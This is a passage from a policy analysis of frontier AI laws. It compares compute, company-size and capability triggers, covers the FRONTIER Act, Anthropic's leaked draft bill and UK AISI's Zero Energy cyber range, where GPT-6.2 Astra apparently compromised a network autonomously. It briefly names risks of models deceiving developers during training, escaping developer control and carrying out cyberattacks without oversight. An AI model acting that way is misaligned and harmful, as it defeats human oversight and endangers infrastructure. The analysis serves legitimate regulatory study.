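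The bill loses some of this advantage because a company must have both high spending and high revenue to leave the bottom tier. A company that had spent $30 billion and sold nothing would stay there. Companies in that tier have to publish a report only when they release a model to outside users, so a company that used its models only internally would have nothing to publish. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still order it to stop. But it would not have to write a risk framework or hire an auditor, even though internal use is one of the main reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give for regulating companies.

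To prevent evasion, the bill adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. Taken literally, though, its definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control each other "through an intermediary", which leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but the drafters could fix it by adding the words "directly or".

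Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in training methods, but these let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

### Two kinds of audit

Most of the bill's duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A separate clause excludes information that people can already find from sources other than general-purpose models. It is unclear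 whether help counts as publicly available once somebody's open-weight model provides it. If it does, each such release could shrink the range of risks that leading developers have to consider.

The annual audit in the middle tier checks whether the company followed its own framework. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but an auditor could still pass a company that followed a mediocre one. The top tier's assessment is more demanding because a licensed *independent verification organisation* must judge whether the measures are adequate. The bill defines measures as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

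The organisation sends its findings to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the organisation then has a week to say whether that is enough. If the organisation believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill doesn't oblige the company to carry out every recommendation, though later regulations could. It also protects organisations from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a disaster. This protection should encourage them to take the work, but it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main reason to do it carefully.

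The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies already in the top tier would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the government used all 180 days, the first assessment might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law. If hacking capabilities kept spreading as fast as they have recently, one that was new when the bill passed could be freely downloadable long before then.

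Reports that start earlier may help more. Large developers would have to begin publishing a framework within a year, and would send the government confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A summary every three months could warn officials about a capability before its release. But if a company discovered the capability just after sending a summary, officials might not learn of it for three months, which is half of a six-month lag.

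### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to all three tiers and cover training, release and internal use. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

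The timetable is tight for the government as well. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until that order is issued, it can bring only constitutional claims against the provisional one. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for most other breaches, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

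Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not stop an unconnected company that had already copied the model's abilities through distillation. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

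### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of them, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is meant to displace. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

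The bill could restrict states that want to regulate a dangerous capability in a smaller company's model. It blocks state duties on "artificial intelligence developers", which it defines as nearly anyone who builds or owns a model of any size. For disclosure and audits, a state could argue that the block doesn't cover smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. The text of the incident reporting clause has no such limit, although its heading refers to "frontier AI". A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from a small developer that federal law doesn't cover.

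The state laws stand for now because the FRONTIER Act is only a bill. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The article mentioned a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits for advanced AI developers, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

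### The four cases

The next table applies three versions of the idea to the invented cases.

| Case | $1 billion spending trigger | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large developer | Covered | Covered, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Covered, in the top tier if three-year revenue exceeds $5 billion |
| 2. Start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
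| 3. Foreign laboratory | Not covered, unless its whole budget is far larger than this training run | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4. App maker | Not covered | Not covered if the altered model stays below 10^26 FLOP in total | Same as SB 53 |

The start-up would need fifty times as much compute to count as a frontier developer, and at $30 million a year it spends less than a tenth of what would put it in the federal bill's middle tier. None of these laws would require it to test its model for hacking ability or tell anyone the results. The Secretary of Commerce couldn't issue an emergency order against it either, because the order must name a frontier developer.

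The federal bill applies to companies operating in foreign commerce, but it does not cover the foreign laboratory because the laboratory used too little compute. If it had used four times as much, it would have had to publish a report along with the weights. It could still have published the weights unless the Secretary ordered it not to.

The app maker's legal status depends on which model it downloaded. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used for a model's original training and for later changes. This stops two companies from staying under the threshold by each doing half the training. But if the app maker spends $1,000 altering a model that somebody else trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, the altered model is above the threshold too. It is unclear whether that makes the app maker a frontier developer. If it does, a tiny company would have to file a report on each new model and could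 face fines of up to $1 million a day under the federal bill. If the app maker started from a model well below the threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, it would clearly not be a frontier developer.

The start-up's model could fall outside these rules even if the large developer in Case 1 had built it. SB 53 and the federal bill cover that company, but it only has to apply the required frameworks to its *frontier* models, and this model used too little compute to qualify. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, the company's duties could extend to the small model. The enacted laws base the weight of a company's duties on its size, but they still use compute to determine which models those duties cover.

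### When smaller developers catch up

Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that their approach has the same problem with the start-up. If highly dangerous capabilities spread widely, they write, regulating large companies may no longer be adequate. They think it would still be necessary, because the leaders' newest models would pose risks that other developers' models did not. These could include new risks, such as a model deceiving its developers during training, and worse versions of familiar ones, such as help with biological weapons from a model that can do more of the work itself.

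They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate models behind the frontier. A second law might cover smaller companies with a dangerous capability if their number were manageable, but it probably wouldn't stay manageable for long. Governments could restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. They most confidently support a huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This protection would probably rely on frontier models, so governments would still need rules for the companies that build them.

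In July 2025, they presented this as a future possibility, but much of it has already happened with hacking. A law based on company size therefore needs to be supplemented much sooner than they seem to have expected, though this doesn't weaken their case for watching the leading developers.

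## Rules that bind models by training compute

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act sort companies by revenue or spending, but they still use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute to decide which models count. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for danger because they can know it early, when they know little else about a model.

### Why compute became the usual measure

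In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compared compute with other measures and judged compute the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look, mainly because more compute generally produces a more capable model. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer adds compute, a pattern researchers call a *scaling law*. Compute is less closely tied to danger, since a particular ability can still appear suddenly.

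A developer can also work out the figure before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is above the European line and below the American one.

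Outsiders can use hardware records to check how much training compute a developer declares. Meta trained one model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, that cluster needs about 69 days to train the model and six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who learns from a data centre how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can tell whether the customer's declared figure is plausible. The check is weaker when a developer owns its chips, because the total shows how much compute the company had but not which model it was used for.

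Other measures lack some of these advantages. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and developers can deliberately raise or lower them. The number of users is unknown until release.

### A filter that decides which models to test

Heim and Koessler see the compute threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the government and test the model, and the results, not the amount of compute, would determine what safeguards the model needs.

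An early version of SB 1047 worked similarly. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, the developer of a model above the compute threshold could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it determined that the model could not cause massive harm. The developer then had to send its reasoning to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

It is worse for a compute threshold to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one, because nobody has to test the dangerous model, while the harmless model's developer only pays for some tests and paperwork. A threshold that triggers only testing should therefore be lower than one that triggers a licence requirement, and it makes little sense to debate 10^25 versus 10^26 without saying what a developer must do after crossing the threshold.

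### How a fixed line drifts

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because models trained below it become more capable, as Anderljung and colleagues foresaw, and a growing number of dangerous models escape the law. Training above the threshold also becomes cheaper, so the law covers more developers.

The rates of progress that Pilz and colleagues collected show how fast this happens. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2023 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the same training run costs about $36 million in 2026. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3.6 million, which many start-ups could pay. Meanwhile, if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, a tenfold saving takes

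ln 10 / ln 2.5 = 2.5 years.

After two and a half years, then, a model with 10^25 FLOP can do what once took 10^26.

The same compute threshold will seem too low to people who worry about start-ups and too high to people who worry about hacking. The FRONTIER Act would allow the threshold only to be raised, which would ease the concern about start-ups but worsen the one about hacking.

### How many models will cross the lines

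Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each compute threshold would cover. They projected the total compute that developers would spend on training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. They repeated the calculation under varied assumptions to get a range of outcomes. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

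Epoch AI's count from June 2025 fits the forecast so far. It had found more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, all released since GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that rate, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast range. Reaching the upper end would require more than six a month. Epoch AI also projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

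These totals are inexact because most leading developers keep their compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. They also count models, not companies. A regulator could more easily oversee a hundred models from ten companies it already knows than a hundred models from eighty companies.

### A line that moves with the largest training run

A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A small agency could plan around that number, and the legislature wouldn't have to keep changing the law.

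The price is that models drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the line stands at 10^26. The large developer's model in Case 1, at 5×10^26, is covered until the largest run passes 5×10^27. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI measured up to 2024, this happens after

ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.2 years.

If that model can help someone attack a power grid, it will still be able to after fourteen months. The law could keep covering a model once it had crossed the threshold, but it would not cover an equivalent model that a second company built in the fifteenth month.

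A relative threshold also makes a developer's duties depend on information its competitors may keep secret. A developer planning a run of 2×10^26 FLOP can't be sure whether the law will apply unless it knows what its competitors are doing. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and exempt nearly every other developer. This makes a relative threshold a poor way to track a known danger, though it works well for tracking whatever is new.

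### What training compute leaves out

Training compute was a better guide to a model's capabilities when developers trained a model once, mostly on human writing, and then released it. Much of what now makes models capable happens outside that training run or is hard to count.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems and its developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. This used to be a small addition at the end of training, but xAI indicated at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that this stage had used about as much compute as the original training. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but it is less clear how much of the work belongs in the total. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on that answer takes about six. A developer that generates ten answers and trains only on the best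 one therefore uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on training. If it reports only the training, it leaves out about three-quarters of the compute.

These rules don't count the compute used to run a model after training, although a model can do more if it reasons for longer or tries again. Suppose it has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on each attempt, and the attacker can check whether the attack works. If the attempts are independent, 45 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts make the model much more dangerous without changing its training compute. In practice the gain would be smaller because a model often repeats the same mistake, but attempts are cheap and prices for using models have been falling.

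Synthetic data causes a similar problem. A developer can have a large model write textbooks, solve exercises or remove bad material from a training set, then train a smaller model on the result. The smaller model benefits from compute that may not appear in its own total, particularly if another company ran the large model. Distillation is the most extreme case. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training smaller models on 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if every example had been 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek had gone through the set three times, this extra training would have taken only about 5×10^21 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the lower threshold.

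Lawmakers can try to cover distilled models explicitly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. But the start-up in Case 2 spent $2 million, so the law would not have covered its model even if it had been distilled entirely from a frontier model. A regulator also can't easily tell from a finished model whose answers it was trained on.

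Even the basic formula can mislead an outsider. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8×10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Counting all the parameters would give about 1.8×10^26, above both. The smaller figure is right because it reflects the operations the chips performed. The developer knows this, but a regulator estimating compute from a model's published size might not. A statute also has to specify whether abandoned runs count, and whether an operation on less precise numbers, which modern chips do faster, counts the same as any other.

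A broad definition of training compute could settle some of these disputes by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. But no definition of training compute can include the compute an attacker uses later.

### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the compute thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere at the time, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to set a fixed threshold. Policymakers had given little scientific justification for their thresholds, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

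Small models keep overtaking larger ones, which is part of the evidence against compute thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released the previous September with 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller than the gap in size, because Meta trained its model on over four times as much text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still enough to bring many models below a threshold they would otherwise have exceeded.

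Hooker recommended thresholds that move as the field changes, separate treatment for specialised areas such as biology, clearer rules on what to count, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. These would be improvements, though an index loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. A developer can quickly estimate training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, but it might argue with a regulator for months over its score on a risk index.

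Testing every model would hurt small firms most, even if compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Suppose thorough dangerous-capability testing costs $200,000 per model. That would add 0.04% to the $500 million compute bill of the developer in Case 1 and 10% to the start-up's bill. For the app maker, it would be 200 times the cost of the alteration. Most of these tests would find nothing, because most small models can't do anything dangerous. A compute threshold exempts nearly all of those models at no cost.

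That is a good reason to have a filter, but it doesn't show that compute will remain a good enough one. The comparison also depends on every model needing the full set of tests. If a cheap first test could rule out most models, the burden on small firms would be much lighter.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

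The policy framework behind the draft tests a developer's size as well as its training compute. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June to cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP *and* either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested a similar exemption for small developers in 2025, with a revenue figure of about $100 million. Sacks would have a strong point if 10^25 FLOP were the only test, because crossing that line would already cost only a few million dollars, and hundreds of models are forecast to be above it within a few years.

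Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", so the size test probably survived. If it did, a start-up could train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP every month without being covered, and Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. The compute threshold would then have very little effect on which companies the law covers, because almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a $10 million training run. It would mainly exclude big software firms that train only small models. If the drafters dropped the size test, or imposed some duties on every developer above the compute threshold, Sacks's warning would be much closer to the truth.

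Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The second argument is stronger, and it also favours a filter over testing everybody. A hundredfold gap in compute is weaker evidence that a model is harmless, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's general score with about an eighty-sixth of the estimated compute.

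Safety advocates objected to the draft for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's sets no standards or licensing for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

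The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that a risk would justify stopping a model only if it were foreseeable and imminent, reached the same scale of harm as in the FRONTIER Act, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue an order first. According to Hashim, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

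The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is a serious weakness in a law based on a compute threshold, because such thresholds go out of date quickly. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

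In places the draft seems weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, which suggested exploring licences for evaluators, having agencies rate them, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. The framework also called for an agency to review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. The draft's provision for court enforcement was no surprise, because the framework had listed it as one option for preventing abuse of the power to block models.

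Cimino answered the critics within days, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded less on the government's power to block models. He wrote that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses this power, but that courts should still apply a meaningful standard, as they do for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

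Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, since he objected to the trigger and they objected to the duties and powers attached to it. A bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of the most important ones. Neither side's proposed changes would do much about a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic acknowledged that problem in June, writing that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense "over time".

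### The four cases at 10^25 and 10^26

The first two columns of results treat compute as the only test. The last adds the size test from Anthropic's framework.

| Case | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large developer, 5×10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2. Start-up, 2×10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3. Foreign laboratory, 3×10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if its AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research spending exceeds $1 billion |
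| 4. App maker, 10^21 for the alteration | Depends on the original model | Depends on the original model | Not covered |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 clearly changes the result only for the foreign laboratory. The change matters because the laboratory publishes its weights, but the framework's size test would probably exempt it again. Whether the rule covers the app maker still depends on the model it started from. If the law counts the original model's training compute, modifying Llama 3.1 405B would put the app maker above the lower threshold but not the higher one.

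To cover the start-up, the legislature would have to lower the threshold below 2×10^24 FLOP. If methods keep improving 2.5-fold a year, another company could train an equally good hacking model with 8×10^23 FLOP a year later. The legislature would then have to cut the threshold by the same factor every year to keep up with this one capability, and each cut would subject many more models that can't hack anything to the rules.

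## Rules triggered by measured dangerous capability

A capability trigger would cover the start-up in Case 2 without regulators having to keep lowering a compute threshold. But it is hard to define the dangerous ability and measure it well enough to base a legal duty on the result.

### From a harm to a duty

One of the harms in SB 1047 is at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody can test a model for that directly, because the damage also depends on who attacks and how well the victims defend themselves. A legislature that wants to prevent this harm has to name an ability that makes it much more likely, and set the level of that ability that triggers the law.

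Developers already write such definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A statute could start from this wording, but a company whose model barely met the definition could argue for years about what "many" and "hardened" mean.

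The next choice is which test to use. For hacking, testers can put the model on a simulated network and see how far it gets. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of having two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, simulate the main steps of an attack, and comparing how many in each group succeed. Small trials of this kind are noisy. If 5 of 50 novices succeeded without the model and 12 of another 50 succeeded with it, the difference would be 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size.

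The law must also specify who runs the test and when. The developer has the best access to the model but also the most to lose from a high score. A government laboratory has less reason to want a low score, but it needs access and expert staff. Testing before release protects the public, but it may come too late to stop someone stealing the weights or misusing the model inside the company. A single test at release also would not cover changes the developer makes later.

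Finally, a positive result has to have a consequence, such as a notice to the regulator, stronger safeguards or a ban on release. Heavier consequences should require stronger evidence. OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls when it could not rule out, after early tests, that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. Being unable to rule out a capability is a sensible standard for extra precautions, but it would be a harsh one for a ban, since a developer can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

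### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Whoever sets the level of a capability trigger is also deciding how much risk to accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures apply, from *risk thresholds*, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000.

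An invented example shows how one kind of threshold could produce the other. Suppose the legislature will accept one chance in 1,000 each year that a model helps someone cause a $500 million cyberattack. Suppose also that 20 people seriously try each year, that safeguards stop nine-tenths of them, and that each of the rest succeeds with probability *q*. The yearly risk is then about

20 × 0.1 × *q* = 2*q*,

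so the model stays within the limit while *q* is below 1 in 2,000. The ability at which *q* reaches that figure becomes the capability threshold. But if the developer publishes the weights, attackers no longer have to get past the safeguards, and the same model carries ten times the acceptable risk. Two models with equal capability can therefore need different treatment.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and a company that wanted to release its model would have reason to choose low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. The same approach seems right for a statute, because legislators can debate whether a one in 1,000 chance is too high but are badly placed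 to debate which hacking test corresponds to it.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the most relevant tests, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practising attacks. It tests whether a model can find and exploit a way through a company network when the builders have not deliberately left one (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

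AISI ran three OpenAI models on it without human help:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical level.

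Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

The test conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect the models in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of a dangerous ability but doesn't show how often an attack on a real, well-defended company would succeed.

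Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is right for a capability trigger, because the trigger depends on what the model could do if those safeguards failed. A regulator would then need to test the safeguards separately to decide what the developer must do next.

### Could a statute use such a test?

A law could cover any model that solves Zero Energy in at least half of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its runs, would be far above that threshold. Even allowing for luck, that result suggests it succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. Models near the threshold would be harder to classify. A model that succeeds half the time would miss the threshold in 38% of ten-attempt tests, and one that succeeds 30% of the time would reach it in 15% of them. Running more attempts would reduce these errors but cost more.

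The statute would also have to specify the test conditions. A limit of 24 hours per attempt would turn at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures, since its median success took 42.6 hours. A spending limit of $200 would do the same. The statute would also need a rule for counting unfinished attempts, because a developer could otherwise avoid triggering the rules by stopping an attempt that seemed likely to succeed.

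Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" group. A law that covered only models able to solve an Elite challenge would exempt this one, although it solved every finished run of Zero Energy. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so a test's own difficulty labels are a doubtful basis for a legal threshold.

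These problems are a reason to keep any single test out of the statute, but the statute can still set a threshold. Drink-driving laws are a workable model. The legislature sets the limit, and officials approve the devices that measure it. An AI law could likewise define the harm and the level of ability, then let an agency choose and update the tests. The agency would have to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact network used in a test could train its model to fail on it. A positive result could create a presumption that the law applies, which the developer could challenge with better evidence.

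Models keep solving AISI's ranges, which is a bigger problem for measuring the leaders' progress than for a legal threshold. If every new model crosses a fixed threshold, every new model has the ability the legislature was worried about. The threshold should change if the danger does, for instance because companies have fixed the kinds of weakness that the models exploit.

### False alarms among a thousand models

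An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so fewer than one in six flagged models would be dangerous.

Now suppose a compute threshold first narrows the field to 50 models, of which 8 are dangerous. The test would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag 2 of the others. Over three-quarters of the flagged models would be dangerous, but the regulator would never test the 2 dangerous models below the threshold, which could easily include the start-up's model in Case 2.

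A cheap first test might work better than compute for choosing which models get the full test. The table below shows average results, assuming that a full test costs $200,000, as before, and that a hypothetical $2,000 first test catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

| Approach | Full tests | Total cost | Dangerous models found | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
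|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model fully | 1,000 | $200 million | 9 | 50 | 1 |
| Filter by compute | 50 | $10 million | 7.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Start with the cheap test | 109 | $24 million | 8.6 | 5 | 1.4 |

Testing every model costs over $100 million for each dangerous model it finds that the compute filter misses. The cheap test finds most of those models for about $10 million each. That advantage would shrink if both tests gave wrong results for the same kinds of model.

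The harm from false alarms depends on the duty they trigger. Sending a regulator fifty unnecessary notices would be a nuisance, but fifty unnecessary bans would seriously damage small companies. The law could require a second, independent test before anything as drastic as a ban.

### Objections to relying on tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that companies would avoid looking for dangerous capabilities is a strong objection to a law that applies only after the developer has found one, but a much weaker objection if the law requires testing first and the penalty for skipping the test is larger than what the developer would lose from a bad result. Regulators and independent researchers can also test models that are on sale or available for download. Small developers that release nothing publicly could still escape notice, but their models would reach fewer people.

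A test also captures a model's ability only at one moment, with one set of tools. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Some of the increase may be luck, since there were so few attempts, but a rule covering models that succeed at least half the time would have exempted the earlier version and covered the newer one. Regulators can give models generous budgets and the best available tools, retest them after major changes, and set the line somewhat below the level they fear. A lower line would mean more false alarms, and no margin can account for every future tool. After a worrying retest, a developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, so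 the first test of an open-weight model has to be much more cautious.

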